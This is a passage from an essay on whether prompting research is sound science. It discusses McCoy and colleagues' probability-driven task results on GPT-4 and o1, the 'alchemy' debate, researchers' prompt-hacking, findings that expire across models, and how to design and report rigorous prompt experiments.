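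| Task | First version | Second version | Accuracy on each (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making an acronym | First letter of each word (common) | Second letter of each word (rare) | 76 and 3 |
| Calculating | 9/5 × x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit (common) | 7/5 × x + 31 (rare) | 33 and 0 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order (common) | Reverse alphabetical order (rare) | 80 and 32 |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending order (common) | Descending order (also common) | 82 and 80 |

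The last row is a useful check on the theory. Alphabetical order appears in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order appear about equally often. If the theory is right, the gap should be large for words and small or absent for numbers, and the researchers found this pattern.

Another prediction was that models would do worse when the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output is the one that maximises

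P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a message encoded by shifting each letter 13 places decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The code for "owl" is "bjy", and the code for "own" is "bja", so a perfect decoder would give "bjy" a probability of 1 if the word is "owl" and 0 if it is "own". Suppose the model's imperfect knowledge of the code makes these probabilities 0.95 and 0.01, and "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" to end such a sentence. The odds are then 0.01 × 1,000 to 0.95, or more than ten to one, in favour of the wrong word, "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' mistakes should look as if they did this calculation, not that models actually do it.

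To test the prediction, they replaced some words in the news sentences with unlikely words of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less likely. With a shift of 13, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51 per cent on the original sentences to 13 per cent on the shuffled ones.

McCoy and colleagues' prediction would have failed if GPT-4 had decoded shifts of 2 and 3 equally well. Explaining a trick after finding it doesn't test the explanation in this way. If "First," had beaten "Let's think step by step" in Kojima and colleagues' comparison of phrases, the same explanations would have fitted equally well. McCoy and colleagues write that most of their experiments began with predictions, which implies that some did not.

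McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for a model, not that the model can't do them. A better prompt found later can easily refute a claim that a model can't do a task, but it refutes a claim that one task is harder than another only if it removes the difference in difficulty. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step, it decoded more shift-cipher messages, but it still did better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13 than with others.

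The theory left some results unexplained. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the web text examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The paper suggests that GPT-4's training data may have a different mix of documents, which is possible, but this explanation came after the result. In the Celsius task, mentioning temperature raised accuracy, as predicted, but so did adding the sentence "In this task, you must return an answer based on an input", which contains no new information.

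### The same tests on reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. The model did much better than older ones, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely.

The gap between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared. Because o1 was close to perfect on several tasks, the researchers made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was again better at sorting the words alphabetically than in reverse. With less likely sentences, it was also better at decoding text shifted by 13 letters than by 12. It made almost no mistakes forming acronyms from first or second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens for second letters. In three of the five pairs of tasks,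 though, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

This is weaker support than the 2023 results. The paper's introduction gives reasons why training for reasoning might or might not remove the effects, so either result would have fit. The researchers also made the tasks harder only after the easier ones showed no gap. That was reasonable because scores were near perfect, but the harder tasks need repeating on models chosen in advance.

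Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) used the same cipher in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* because a shift's difficulty and its frequency on the web can vary separately. According to *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 could decode a Caesar cipher but failed to encode one, and it often questioned its own answer because the output "does not make sense in English". A preference for likely text would produce this doubt. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that its method for generating instructions led to larger gains on rare cipher shifts than on common ones, though GPT-4o's accuracy fell.

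### The charge of alchemy

At a machine learning conference in December 2017, the Google researcher Ali Rahimi said that "Machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports. He was criticising the whole field, over a year before GPT-2, but people have since made the same complaint about prompting.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded the theory of optics, and the steam engine preceded thermodynamics. He also said that attitudes like Rahimi's had led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked.

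LeCun's reply shows that people can use a technique before there is a theory of it, but it does less to address the worry about false discoveries. It's easy to see when a steam engine doesn't work, but a useless prompt can seem to help by luck, as the Star Trek prompt did.

Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed remedies that don't depend on theory. According to the Live Science article *Google AI Expert*, these included deleting parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works, and running basic sanity tests on its results. Researchers have run similar tests on prompts by randomising the labels in examples or replacing valid reasoning steps with invalid ones. The charge is therefore fair against many of the posts from 2020, but much less so against the best experiments since.

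### Prompt hacking

In psychology, p-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. In *Prompting Considered Harmful*, Morris (2024) fears that AI research has an equivalent, which she calls prompt-hacking. Even a well-meaning researcher might try hundreds of prompts and report only the successful one, or fail to check whether it still works after a small rewording, on another model or on a second run.

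Holtzman and Tan reply that the real problem is "insufficient prompt optimization". Since they evaluate a model and its prompt together, they count a better score from a better prompt as a real ability. This is a good reply when the question is whether a model can do something at all, if the success holds up on new questions. It doesn't justify reporting only the luckiest of forty scores, or comparing a heavily tuned prompt with an untuned baseline.

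*Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) is about researchers who use models to analyse data about subjects other than the models themselves. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether newspapers became more hostile to cyclists after a new law, and has a model label 5,000 articles. The first prompt shows no change, so the researcher rewrites it until the labels show one. Kosch and Feger call this PARKing, short for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". Optimising the prompt further would make the problem worse, because the researcher is optimising for the desired conclusion.

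Kosch and Feger advise against using language models for most data analysis, which seems too strong. The researcher could have people label a sample of the articles, choose the prompt that agrees best with them on that sample, and only then look for a change over time. Human labellers also disagree with one another, and other researchers can rerun a saved prompt on an open model. But a researcher can also get wrong results without deliberately tuning the prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines such accidental errors in a large replication study and warns that even a good model with a careful prompt can produce bad science.

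Morris also objects to prompting as a way for ordinary people to use AI. Prompts look like natural language, she argues, but small changes that a person would ignore can alter the output. She wants prompting replaced over time by true natural-language interfaces, menus or sketching, depending on the task. She may be right about design, but her objection doesn't rule out experiments on prompts. Developers of an interface that frees users from worrying about wording would still need to test that wording no longer matters.

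### Findings that expire

Another objection is that a finding about one model may be useless for the next. Holtzman and Tan reply that few-shot prompting and chain of thought have worked across many families of large models, and that testing a result on several models shows whether it is general or peculiar to one model.

This reply works for broad techniques, but not for the order of examples or for exact wordings such as APE's best sentence. Even a broad technique can lose its practical value once developers train it into their models. A result that names its model and date remains true, but it isn't enough for someone choosing a prompt for a new model. "Embers of Autoregression" answers the objection better, because its theory implies which tasks will be harder for a model that nobody has tested yet.

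Holtzman and Tan also argue that prompt sensitivity helps researchers because it reveals what influences a model. This is true when a difference between prompts recurs in new tests and suggests a further prediction. A list of comma changes that raise or lower one model's score is of little scientific use if the effects do neither.

### Prompting and the study of model internals

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model's weights and internal values produce its behaviour. Holtzman and Tan compare it with prompting using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. For a model decoding a cipher, they would be:

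| Level | What researchers want to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system does, and why | It turns coded text into English, with a bias towards likely sentences because of its training |
| Algorithmic | What steps and representations it uses | It counts back through the alphabet, or recalls memorised pairs of letters |
| Implementation | What physically carries out the steps | Particular weights and attention heads |

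Holtzman and Tan think prompting is strongest at the computational level, interpretability is strongest at the implementation level, and both contribute to the algorithmic level. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise places McCoy and colleagues' work at the computational level.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of small transformers and worked out the whole algorithm they had learned for modular addition. This is the arithmetic of a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks turned the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them. Later work found that networks can learn more than one method for the same task. If two networks always give the same outputs, no prompt can show that they use different methods, but examining their internals can.

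Researchers can use prompts on models of any size, including models whose weights are secret, without knowing in advance which part of the network matters. Holtzman and Tan note that the work on induction heads followed earlier observations of models copying text. Research on filler tokens likewise moved from Greenblatt's prompts to Brauer and colleagues' study of internal values.

Holtzman and Tan go further and claim that prompting first unlocked "nearly every major capability" of language models. Their three examples are few-shot learning, chain of thought and Constitutional AI. Chain of thought fits the claim best because it worked on existing models without further training, although the idea of writing out the working is older. Few-shot learning fits less well because solved examples became effective only after OpenAI trained a model much larger than GPT-2.

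Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is mainly a training method. Developers prompt a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, then train it on the revised answers, which makes the change last. Reinforcement learning has also brought large gains without any change to the prompt, as in DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

The claim is also hard to refute because Holtzman and Tan define prompting as interacting with a model in natural language and observing what it does. By that definition, almost any demonstration that a model can do something counts as prompting, whether a clever phrase or a year of training made it possible. The narrower claim that people have discovered many of the uses of trained models by trying prompts is more plausible.

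### Turning trial and error into evidence

Suppose someone notices that a model makes fewer mistakes on word problems when the prompt tells it to check the units. To test this, they could first write down the hypothesis and the smallest gain that would matter, say 2 percentage points. They would then write five versions of the instruction, and five irrelevant sentences of similar length as controls. The controls matter because McCoy and colleagues found that even an uninformative sentence could raise accuracy.

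Next they would choose three models and 400 questions that nobody had used while developing the prompts. Each model would answer every question ten times with each of the ten prompts, for a total of 120,000 answers. Repeated answers show how reliable a model is on each question, and using several models shows whether the effect is limited to one of them.

Suppose that on one model, the five versions of the instruction change accuracy by 4, 3, 5, −1 and 4 points compared with the average control. The mean is 3 points, and the variation between versions gives it a standard error of about 1. With only five versions, the average effect of similar wordings could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 6 points. Testing thousands more questions would not narrow this range much, because most of the uncertainty comes from having tested so few wordings. A study with only one wording could not estimate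 this uncertainty.

A report on a prompting experiment should include the exact model version and every prompt tried, including the failures. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 reversed lists of words much better in OpenAI's chat product than through the API, so the name "GPT-4" alone would not have been enough to repeat their work. Morris wants conferences and journals to require authors to report how they produced their prompts and why they discarded others. Kosch and Feger recommend recording the whole sequence of prompts and registering the planned ones before the study. They also ask services that host research records, such as Zenodo, to support this.

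Some prompting research involves judging open-ended text rather than marking answers right or wrong. For such research, Shah's "From Prompt Engineering to Prompt Science" borrows methods from qualitative social science. According to Holtzman and Tan, Shah recommends labelling outputs systematically, having people cross-check the results and following procedures that others can repeat.

Registration doesn't suit exploratory prompting, since nobody can register a hypothesis they haven't thought of yet. It is enough to label such work as exploration and then test the result on new data. Even when prompts are registered, a researcher might have tried them privately first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the study for an unreleased model. Nobody can tune a prompt on a model they can't access, and if the effect appears once the model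 is released, it has also held across a change of model.
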